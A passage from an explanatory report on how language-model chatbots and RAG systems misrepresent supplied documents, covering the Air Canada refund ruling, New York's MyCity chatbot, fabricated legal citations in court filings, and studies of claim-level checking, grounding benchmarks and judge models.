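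Renumbering articles makes this worse. In the 1998 version of China's Securities Law, article 82 dealt with takeover bids. By 2014, that provision had become article 89, and article 82 prohibited the misuse of public funds to trade securities. When asked for article 82 as of August 2014, DeepSeek-R1 searched the web and returned the rule on takeover bids. It noted in its reasoning that the search result it used dated from 1998, but wrongly inferred from two other pages that the text had stayed the same.

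A model can show recency bias on some rules and give outdated answers on others, because the version it reproduces probably depends on how often each appears in its training data. A rule that stood for decades and changed last year will mostly appear in its old form, while a reform from ten years ago may have displaced the earlier wording almost everywhere.

### Policies inside organisations

The tests in this section use statutes, court cases and contracts, so their error rates may not hold for employer or university policies. Memorised knowledge can also cause different errors with internal policies than with statutes. If a company never published its old leave policy, a model is unlikely to have memorised it. But the model will have learned from many published templates and from employment law, so it may add a notice period that most leave policies contain but the company's does not.

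Old versions are then mainly a problem for the search step. A shared drive may contain the policy from 2023, a draft from 2024 and the final text from 2025, all with the same title. A date filter works only if someone has recorded when each version applied. For German federal law, Prior and colleagues could take those dates from a private website. For Chinese law, *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) relied on law students to record when each provision was in force across 13 sets of amendments. An organisation would have to keep such records itself. A file's last-modified date is a poor substitute, since correcting a typo in the 2023 policy would make it look like the newest version.

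## Contradiction and misrepresentation in use

Organisations use chatbots to answer questions about their policies because most people will not read the policies. People act on the answers when they book a flight, turn away a tenant or file a brief. An answer that contradicts the document can lead them to break a rule or lose money. If an answer attributes a claim to a document that does not contain it, they rely on a source that does not support them, even if the claim is correct. An answer that mixes the document with memorised knowledge may contradict itself, or contradict what the same system told someone else, so that people under the same rule are treated differently.

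Public records of such cases rarely show what caused the error. Tracing an error to memorised knowledge requires the full prompt, including any retrieved passages, and preferably a closed-book answer from the same model. Journalists seldom have these, and courts can usually decide who is liable without them.

### The Air Canada refund

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offered to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, quotes the chatbot's reply from a screenshot. According to the reply, customers who needed to travel immediately "or have already travelled" could claim the reduced rate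 within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue.

The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's policy, which contradicted the reply because it did not allow requests after travel.

Moffatt bought two one-way tickets and applied for the reduced rate on 17 November. Moffatt and Air Canada exchanged emails for almost three months. In February 2023, after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The employee pointed out the link and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but Air Canada still did not pay a refund.

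Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company providing a service to a consumer. |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot's reply was inconsistent with the policy page. |
| It made the statement negligently | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. |
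| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare. |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

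The airline's last defence relied on its tariff, its standard terms for carrying passengers. It described those terms to the tribunal but did not supply them, so the defence failed for lack of proof.

Rivers awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, including taxes and charges. (The decision contains two ten-dollar addition errors; its own figures give 670.88.) Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to 812.02 dollars.

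The decision does not establish how the chatbot worked or what caused its error, because Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the system. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the reply could have been fixed text that someone at the airline wrote incorrectly or forgot to update. It is unknown whether memorised knowledge played any part. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of law that had previously focused on pre-programmed tools, but Rivers did not find that this tool was not pre-programmed.

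### New York's MyCity chatbot

In October 2023, New York City launched MyCity, a chatbot that ran on Microsoft's AI service and answered business owners' questions about city rules. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages". When reporters tested it in March 2024, the chatbot answered that businesses could take a share of their workers' tips and could refuse cash, and that landlords could reject tenants who paid with housing vouchers (The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence*, 2024). All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers. Quartz found the voucher rule on the city's own website, which dates the ban to 2008.

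These answers mostly put people other than the user at risk. A landlord who followed the advice would have broken the law, and the tenant would have lost the flat without ever seeing the conversation. The tests do not show that any business acted on the answers.

They do show that the chatbot gave different people different answers. A tenant lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if their landlord failed to make repairs, and posted a screenshot of the reply, a firm "no". Reporters then asked the same question twice in identical words, and both replies were very different from the one the lawyer had received. The city may have been changing the system at the time, but a language model's answers can also vary without any change. In the invented example used earlier for section 574b, the model wrote "text" with a probability of 0.73 and "written" with a probability of 0.27. The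 chance that two tenants who ask the same question get different answers is

$$2 \times 0.73 \times 0.27 \approx 0.39$$

Among ten tenants, at least two would get different answers about 96% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token would remove this source of variation, but answers could still differ if the tenants worded the question differently or the search returned different pages.

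Inconsistent answers also make complaints harder to prove. An operator that investigates by repeating the question may get the correct answer and conclude that the customer misread the original one. Moffatt had a screenshot of the original answer, which ruled out a misreading.

The problems lasted into 2025. That March, the city extended the chatbot to questions about government services in general. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), published in December, concluded that the chatbot appeared unable to provide accurate or consistent information. The agency responsible disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, according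 to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

The cause of MyCity's errors is unknown, because nobody has published the pages that the system retrieved for each question. Two of the errors could plausibly come from memorised knowledge. Shops in much of the United States can legally refuse cash, and landlords in many states can legally refuse vouchers, so a model that had learned those rules would give the same answers for the city if the search missed the city's rule or the model didn't use it. Memorised knowledge explains the error about tips less well, because federal law also forbids employers to keep them.

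### Real cases and invented ones

Lawyers who use AI to draft court filings face a similar risk. A filing may cite a real decision for something the judges never held, and anyone who checks only that the decision exists will miss the error.

In January 2026, plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees filed such a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery. Vice Chancellor Lori Will described what followed in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026). The defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using generative AI to revise the brief without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version. This version removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements. The lawyer then insisted that the authorities "are real" and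 "support the arguments advanced".

One of them was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 Delaware decision. Even the corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries, people who must act in another's interest, almost always have personal financial stakes aligned with the organisations they serve. Will found no such idea in *Perconti*, which concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

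The correction arguably made the brief worse. A reader can search a judgment for quoted words and see at once that they are missing. Without quotation marks, the sentence looks like a lawyer's summary, and the reader has to read the case to refute it.

It is unknown whether memorised knowledge caused the *Perconti* error. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product that the lawyer used to help draft and condense arguments. The published accounts do not establish whether the prompt ever included the text of *Perconti*. If it did, the model misrepresented a supplied document; otherwise, it had only the draft and its memory to work from. The false principle looks more like an invention than a recalled fact, since it isn't in the case and it suited the plaintiffs' argument. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the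 Mirage* notes that AI fictions often favour the user.

Will had already seen this problem in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (Will, 2025), where some of the authorities cited in a motion did not support the propositions they were cited for. Brinsa also describes a federal prosecutor who submitted a filing with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. He told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

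An invented case is easier to expose, as long as someone looks it up. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor at England's Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence. She cited *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times in her written record of the decision, which the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed six days later. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October to the boy's lawyers, who discovered that *R v J* does not exist. By 15 October, the prosecutor had signed a witness statement in which she called the citation an error.

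She said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the propositions in her record were not in that case either. The problem had changed from an invented citation to a disputed description of a real case, much like the one in Delaware.

The High Court did not need to settle that dispute. In its judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), it called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error made no difference to the outcome. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges asked only whether the principles in the record were wrong in law or contrary to CPS guidance. Several were uncontroversial, and the court rejected the criticisms of the others. The boy's challenge failed on this point because the principles were legally sound, but the record had attributed them to a case that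 did not exist, so nobody could have learned the law from the cited source.

The judges did not explain how the citation got into the record. The Guardian, which Bot Mutiny cites, understands that it came from an AI answer generated during an internet search. If so, the model had search results but still made up a case. Memorised knowledge would explain this only loosely, because the model had learned what English citations look like but no *R v J* with that citation existed for it to memorise.

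Invented cases can also go undetected for months. In an extradition appeal, *Tobosaru* [2026] EWHC 1720 (Admin), the CPS cited two authorities that did not exist. It accepted that generative AI was the likely source, according to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026). Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the citations passed from the CPS's grounds of opposition into a document by junior counsel. Nobody identified them as fake when the court considered whether to let the appeal proceed, although both citations were in the papers.

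The British barrister Matthew Lee keeps a tracker of such incidents, which had reached 101 entries by November 2026, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026). The tracker includes suspected and disputed errors, and many lower-court decisions are never made public, so it can't give an error rate. It probably also misses more misdescriptions of real cases than invented cases, which a source quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) describes as "more easily recognizable" than errors attributed to real ones.

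### Who answers for the error

In these cases, responsibility fell on whoever used the answer. Air Canada paid because the chatbot was part of its website. That reasoning would apply as well to a language model, a scripted menu or a badly written page, so Moffatt did not have to explain the error. The decision has little weight as precedent, though. In an exchange among law academics, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Low, 2024), Steve Hedley called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

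Under Delaware's Rule 11, lawyers certify with their signature that existing law supports their legal arguments, as far as they can tell after a reasonable inquiry. Will called this duty nondelegable and wrote that a lawyer cannot fulfill it by relying on a paralegal, "much less on an artificial intelligence program". In November 2026, she ordered the lawyer in *Leiske* to pay $2,500 personally. According to Brinsa, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool.

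The firm would normally have shared responsibility, but Will spared it because its policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed training on AI ethics before the brief was filed. The New Law Journal (2025) reports that in *Ayinde*, a 2025 English case about fictitious citations, the High Court held that heads of chambers and law firm partners must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone understands their duties. Possible sanctions include costs orders, striking out the case and referral to a regulator.

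Penalties vary a good deal. In August 2026, a federal judge in Delaware, Choe-Groves (2026), warned a lawyer over AI errors but imposed no sanction. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* summarises another Delaware federal case, in which a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. Clients can be fined too. The law firm Hinshaw, which represented the winning side in a New York appeal, reports that the court fined the opposing lawyer $7,500 and his client $2,500.

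Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that a British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers who decline to use AI could also face liability.

None of these rulings decided whether the company that supplied the model should bear part of the loss. Moffatt claimed only against Air Canada, and Will's order covered only the lawyer and his firm. An operator could try to recover its losses from its supplier, and the cause of the error would then matter much more than it did to Moffatt. The supplier might blame an outdated page in the operator's collection, while the operator might blame the model for ignoring a correct one. Retrieval logs would help settle this, but the supplier would hold most of the evidence of what the model had learned in pretraining.

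### What disclaimers do

After the first report on MyCity, the city added a more prominent warning to double-check answers through the links provided and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. A reporter then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it answered yes. By January 2026, visitors had to accept the chatbot's limitations before using it.

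Such a warning leaves the checking to the user, who may have turned to the chatbot to avoid reading the source. In *Moffatt*, Rivers refused to require customers to check, but his decision mentions no warning beside the chatbot. A clear warning might have made it harder to show that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. Rivers also did not decide whether a contract term could have protected the airline, since Air Canada never produced its terms. Low wondered whether they included an "entire agreement" clause, which limits the contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer in Canada.

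A supplier's warning offers lawyers little protection and, if anything, is evidence that they knew they had to check. It also doesn't help people who never see it, such as a tenant whose landlord was wrongly told by a chatbot that accepting housing vouchers is optional.

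## Checking an answer against the document

To check an answer against a supplied document, researchers mostly use claim-level checking. A person or program splits the answer into claims, compares each claim with the document, labels it as supported, unsupported or contradicted, and counts the labels.

Suppose a tenant supplies the current first sentence of section 574b and gets an answer containing four claims: "You must object in text form. Your signed letter must reach the landlord two months before the lease ends and must give your reasons."

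| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| The objection must be in text form. | Supported |
| The tenant must send a signed letter. | Contradicted |
| The objection must arrive two months before the lease ends. | Unsupported |
| The objection must give reasons. | Unsupported |

Three of the claims share a sentence, so a checker that labelled whole sentences would not show which part contradicts the document. But splitting a sentence into claims can lose information. RefChecker, a program that several of the studies below use or build on, reduces each claim to a subject, a relation and an object, such as "objection, requires, text form". That format has no obvious place for a condition, and the two-month deadline applies only if the landlord gave timely notice of it.

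*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a claim as faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

Researchers then report two main rates. Let answer $i$ contain $m_i$ claims, of which $b_i$ are bad, meaning unsupported or contradicted. Over $N$ answers, the claim-level rate (CL) and the answer-level rate (AL) are

$$\text{CL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{b_i}{m_i} \qquad\qquad \text{AL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[b_i>0]$$

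where $\mathbf{1}[b_i>0]$ is 1 if the answer has at least one bad claim and 0 otherwise. The tenant's answer adds 3/4 to the first sum and 1 to the second. "Strict" versions of both rates count only contradicted claims, so the same answer would add 1/4 and 1.

### The Luxembourg study

*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, University of Luxembourg, August 2026) applied this method to eight legal RAG systems. The systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and 168 in French about a national civil code. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four models. BM25 ranks passages by the keywords they share with the question, while E5 uses a neural network to rank them by similarity of meaning.

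| System | GDPR: bad claims | GDPR: answers with a bad claim | GDPR: strict, answers | Civil code: bad claims | Civil code: answers with a bad claim | Civil code: strict, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% | 29.5% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 45.8% | 24.4% |
| BM25 + Mixtral 8x7B | 3.4% | 20.1% | 20.8% | 16.4% | 41.1% | 27.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% | 4.1% | 15.5% | 20.8% |
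| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 1.2% | 8.3% | 16.6% |
| E5 + Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 32.1% | 27.9% |
| E5 + Mixtral 8x7B | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% | 4.7% | 13.7% | 20.2% |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 11.4% | 3.3% | 9.5% | 14.8% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% | 4.9% | 22.0% | 20.8% |

Between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one bad claim, and most of those contained exactly one. On the GDPR questions, GPT-5 with BM25 made an average of 17.9 claims per answer, of which 1.5% were bad. If errors were independent and every answer had the average length, the share of affected answers would be

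$$1-(1-0.015)^{17.9} \approx 0.24$$

The observed share was 20.1%, or 30 of 149 answers. Those 30 answers contained 51 bad claims, so the errors clustered somewhat. Variation in answer length also lowers the expected share. On the civil code, GPT-5 made 7.5 claims per answer, and 1.2% of its claims were bad. The formula then predicts 8.7%, close to the observed 8.3%. GPT-5 therefore looks more than twice as unreliable per answer on the GDPR as on the civil code, mostly because its GDPR answers were longer.

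The strict rates need caution. Every contradicted claim is also a bad claim, so a strict rate should never exceed the ordinary one, but it does in five of the sixteen pairs of answer-level rates in the table, perhaps because claims were checked against different texts for the two rates. RefChecker, the program that assigns the labels, is also poor at recognising contradictions, as the same researchers found when they introduced the benchmark in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). A legal expert identified seven contradicted claims in the GDPR material. The reported precision and recall imply that RefChecker found one of them and wrongly labelled about 37 other claims as contradicted. On the civil code, it found 8 of 24 and wrongly labelled about 25 others. The strict rates are therefore too unreliable to establish what Das and colleagues conclude from them, that GPT-5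 contradicts the evidence less often than GPT-4.

A different problem with the ordinary rates is that they leave out some memorised knowledge. They match the benchmark's "hallucination" measure, which counts a claim only if neither the retrieved text nor the reference answer supports it. A correct claim from memory is therefore left out if the reference answer includes it. The benchmark reports such claims separately as "self knowledge", and they made up 0.7% to 8.6% of all claims. For GPT-5 with E5 on the GDPR, 5.6% of claims counted as hallucinated, but 14.3% had no support in the retrieved text.

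The study's closest measure of memory is "self knowledge", which rose when the search performed worse. With BM25, the passages retrieved for GPT-5 on the GDPR contained 86% of the reference answers' claims, and self knowledge was 1.6%. With E5, the figures were 65% and 8.6%. We would expect this if the model filled gaps from memory, since the GDPR is widely available online. But self knowledge covers only correct claims, so the study doesn't show how many wrong claims came from memory and how many from misreading or guesswork. To separate these, researchers would need to collect closed-book answers or change a fact in the document and see whether the answer changes too.

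### Questions with a false premise

One GDPR question is based on the false premise that the law requires companies to submit their assessments and safeguards to a public registry. The benchmark has only 13 such questions. GPT-5 with BM25 made no bad claims on any of them, while Mixtral with BM25 made at least one in each of its five answers about the civil code.

To check their results, Das and colleagues ran the six systems that didn't use Mixtral on 142 more questions written by an outside legal expert. Many more of these had false premises, including 26 of the 71 GDPR questions. GPT-5 with BM25 now made bad claims in 30.8% of its answers to false-premise questions on the GDPR and 32.3% on the civil code, so its perfect score on the benchmark was probably due in part to the small sample.

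All six systems did worst on false premises among the kinds of GDPR question in the breakdown. On the civil code, two systems did worst on false premises and four on factual questions, though there were very few factual questions. GPT-4 with E5 handled false premises best, with bad claims in 11.5% of its GDPR answers and 6.5% of its civil code answers. It also had the lowest overall rates on the expert's questions, 4.2% for the GDPR and 8.5% for the civil code. GPT-5 with BM25 did best on the benchmark's civil code questions, but its rate rose from 8.3% there to 33.8% on the expert's.

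That change matters because GPT-4 wrote the benchmark questions, and a single expert reviewed them. The expert's own questions are probably a better guide to practice, though there are fewer of them. All the models are also well behind current ones.

### Commercial tools and policy documents

In their Luxembourg study, Das and colleagues took their question categories from *Hallucination-Free?* by Magesh and colleagues (2025), an earlier study of commercial legal research tools. They report that it found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, while vendors were promoting such tools as a safeguard against hallucination. The most common error was "misgrounding", in which a tool cited a genuine source that did not support its answer. Magesh and colleagues graded the answers by hand, which is expensive but avoids the problems of automatic checkers. The Luxembourg study does not update their figures,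 because Das and colleagues assembled their own systems instead of testing products on sale.

Evidence on policy documents is weaker. In *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (January 2026), Maharjan and Yadav asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, ten questions about policy guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They report an average faithfulness score of 0.35 out of 1 for its closed-book answers, 0.62 with a basic search, and 0.80 when a second model re-ranked the search results.

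However, the ten scores for the re-ranking system average 0.70, not 0.80. Its advantage over the basic system comes entirely from one question about reporting infectious diseases, on which it scored 0.80 and the basic system scored 0. Both systems average 0.69 on the other nine questions. The study suggests that supplying the documents helps, but it can't show that re-ranking does.

### Grounding benchmarks

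Some developers and companies maintain public leaderboards that rank models by how faithful their answers are to a supplied document, a quality they often call grounding. Google DeepMind (2024) launched one of the best known, FACTS Grounding, with 1,719 examples. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The subjects include law, finance and medicine.

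*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, which uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judge models. An answer passes only if every claim that needs support has it. The judges also fail answers that are too vague or incomplete, since a model could otherwise score well by writing almost nothing. The leaderboard also tests how many factual questions models can answer without a document.

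| Model, December 2025 | Grounding | Closed-book questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Greater factual knowledge did not make a model more faithful to its document. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than its predecessor on closed-book questions but lower on grounding, and o3 scored nearly twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash on closed-book questions but about half as high on grounding. The newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported in March 2026 that GPT-5.2 led the grounding test with 76.17%. Developers have since released several stronger models, so these scores describe older systems.

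A score of 70% does not mean that 30% of answers were unfaithful, because some failed for being incomplete and the judges made mistakes in both directions. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 answers. The published figures imply that people accepted 252 and rejected 68. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the rejected answers and failed 42 of the accepted ones. GPT-5 passed 22 of the rejected answers and failed 69 of the accepted ones. The two kinds of error partly cancel out, so Gemini passed 77% of all answers, close to the human raters' 79%. An average can therefore look accurate even when the judge misses half of the unfaithful answers.

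These two judges still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the three judges in the benchmark's first version. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 58 of the 68 rejected answers when given that version's prompt.

### When the judge already knows the answer

A judge model has usually learned from much of the same material as the model it grades. If an answer adds the correct two-month deadline to a source sentence that doesn't mention one, the judge may pass it because the deadline matches what the judge learned in training. Both models have then relied on memorised knowledge instead of the document, and the check misses the error.

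Experiments confirm that memorised knowledge affects grading. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had 13 judge models grade answers against a reference answer, then replaced some references with wrong ones. For a question about a goalkeeper, they might replace Gianluigi Buffon with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann, or with Joyce John II, who is not a footballer. The judges were supposed to follow the reference even when it was wrong.

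GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the researchers drew the wrong reference at random from other answers of the same type. The judges had almost no trouble when the new reference matched an answer they already treated as correct, so their own knowledge probably caused the errors, rather than an inability to follow the instructions. More detailed prompts did not solve the problem, but newer models and reasoning helped more. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on the science questions without reasoning but 13.8 with it.

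The largest losses came from judges rejecting answers that matched the altered reference. In *Task Matters*, GPT-4o similarly marked down an answer that faithfully repeated bad medical advice. Lee and colleagues also tested true answers that contradicted the reference, but not true claims that a document doesn't mention. Those are harder to judge because nothing in the document conflicts with them. Judges could plausibly accept such claims, but these experiments don't measure that risk.

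A model used as a judge can also favour its own output. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026), a study of models that fill in missing facts in a database, DeepSeek-V3 rated 33.7% of its own additions as faithful on one dataset. An independent judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted only 14.1% of them. Self-preference may not explain the whole difference, because the smaller judge may have been stricter.

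Changing the judge can change the outcome of a comparison. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (November 2026), a pilot study, a stronger judge flagged many more added claims than a weaker one in the same answers, and an apparent difference between two models disappeared. The study also tested RAGAS, a common automatic measure of faithfulness, on 20 answers that the author had labelled by hand. RAGAS flagged all 20, including five that the author considered clean. It counted advice, arithmetic on the supplied figures and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported. Optimising for that score would discourage abstention.

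Some judging tasks are much easier because the claim to check is known in advance. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) placed a particular claim in each document, and its judge only had to determine how the model had treated that claim. The judge agreed with the majority of five human annotators on all 100 outputs they labelled as faithful or unfaithful. A judge checking a whole answer must first find every claim in it and then search the document for each one.

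Even a fairly accurate judge can give a misleading rate when errors are rare. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared judge models with a human annotator on 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 29%. If a judge errs on a share $\varepsilon$ of sentences in either direction and the true rate of bad sentences is $p$, the measured rate is

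$$p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon$$

With $p$ = 1.5% and $\varepsilon$ = 10%, the measured rate is 11.2%, and nearly nine in ten flagged sentences are false positives. If the true rate doubles to 3%, the measured rate rises only to 12.4%. Real judges don't err equally in both directions, but a claim-level rate of one or two per cent, like GPT-5's in the Luxembourg study, is smaller than the error rate of many judges.

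### One experiment, two judges

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026), a study from Charles University in Prague, shows how much the choice of judge can matter to research on context-memory conflict. It tested whether nine open-weight models were less faithful to information they had reason to disbelieve. The models had to turn short database entries, each with a subject, a relation and an object, into natural sentences rather than answer questions.

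The entries were based on local Czech and Slovak facts. The researchers made a counterfactual version by swapping people, places or dates for others of the same type, and a fictional version with invented names. They asked the models for sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a minority language spoken in Germany. They collected 11,388 outputs from each model, and judges scored each output for faithfulness from 1 to 5.

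To choose a judge, the researchers annotated 540 outputs to improve the judging prompt, then another 108 to test it. They measured agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa. Kimi K3 scored 0.71 on both sets. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview scored 0.56 on the first set but only 0.35 on the second, even though the researchers had tuned the prompt with it. Claude Opus 5 agreed most closely with the annotators but would have cost too much to run on all the outputs.

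The comparison used 912 sets of entries that existed in all three versions. With Kimi as the judge, counterfactual entries lowered the average faithfulness score by 0.049 points and fictional ones by 0.030. With DeepSeek judging the same outputs, counterfactual entries lowered it by 0.177 points, more than three times as much. A team that had used only DeepSeek might have reported a clear conflict effect. Checking DeepSeek's overall agreement with human scores would not have revealed the problem, because its scores were within one point of the human ones 81% of the time on the first set.

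Even the smaller penalty may come partly from the judge. On the annotated outputs, Kimi scored true entries 0.35 points higher than the humans did, but counterfactual ones only 0.16 points higher. The difference of 0.19 is about four times the size of the penalty. The researchers also tested the effect of telling the judges whether each entry was true, counterfactual or fictional. DeepSeek's scores rose by 0.148 and its agreement with the human labels fell, while Kimi's scores changed little more than they did when it repeated the task.

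In a few cases, the models relied on memorised knowledge instead of the entry they were given. When an entry dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because that was before Kryl's birth. But telling the models to treat every entry as authoritative barely changed the average score, which suggests that such corrections were rare.

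The study is good evidence that a conflict effect can be very small, at least for this task. Turning an entry into a sentence is close to copying, and earlier experiments also found that contradictions have little effect on copying. The models also often had little memorised knowledge for the entries to contradict. When asked to sort entries into true, counterfactual and fictional, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the small ones were close to the 33% expected from guessing.

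### Citations

Citations make an answer faster to check because they direct the reader to the passage that should support each claim. They also allow a stricter test, comparing each claim with the cited passage instead of the whole document. If the tenant's answer had cited the first sentence of section 574b for the two-month deadline, anyone who looked it up would have seen the mistake.

A citation doesn't show that anyone has compared the answer with the document, though. The tools Magesh and colleagues tested mostly cited real sources, but their main failure was still misgrounding, which means citing a source that doesn't support the claim. A reader who takes a citation as a sign of reliability may be worse off than one who has no citation and knows the claim needs checking. Citations also help little with claims about what a document leaves out, since no single passage can confirm them.

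### Small trained detectors

Large judge models are expensive to run on every answer, so some developers train smaller models only to detect unfaithful claims. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues describe one such model, which the company Vectara has used since 2023 to rank language models.

Si and colleagues trained FaithLens, a detector with eight billion parameters, in two stages. They first trained it on existing examples that a larger model had labelled and explained, after discarding those with wrong labels or unhelpful explanations. They then rewarded it for correct verdicts and for explanations that enabled a weaker model to reach the right verdict. FaithLens had a higher average score than GPT-5.2 and o3 across 12 sets of test data, at much lower cost. Users can also compare its explanations with the document. A small detector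 has probably memorised fewer facts than a large judge, which might make it less likely to accept a claim that is true but missing from the document, but the average score doesn't show whether it does.

Average scores also don't show how well a detector works when an operator can tolerate few false alarms. A chatbot that blocks or rewrites every flagged answer will frustrate users if the detector often flags good ones. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, therefore measured how many errors detectors catch when the warning threshold is set so that they flag at most 1% of faithful answers.

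On RAGTruth, the collection of annotated model outputs described earlier, a detector with eight billion parameters was right 85.7% of the time at its normal threshold. It caught 75.6% of unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 12.2% of faithful ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught only 6.9% of unfaithful answers. Across datasets, the share it caught ranged from 57.4% on questions about Covid to 3.0% on DROP, a test of reading comprehension.

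In these tests, the detector wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that detectors were more accurate overall with reasoning, but generally caught more errors without it when few false alarms were allowed. Reasoning made the detectors nearly certain even when they were wrong, so raising the threshold for flagging an error could no longer separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones. Combining the scores from both modes kept most of the advantages of each.

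Suppose a system produces 1,000 answers, of which 100 are unfaithful, and the detector performs as it did on RAGTruth. At the normal threshold, it flags about 76 of the unfaithful answers and about 110 of the faithful ones. Roughly 3% of the unflagged answers are unfaithful. With the 1% limit, it flags only 9 faithful answers but also only 7 unfaithful ones, so more than 9% of the unflagged answers are unfaithful, compared with 10% without a detector.

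## Why pretraining corpora cannot be audited

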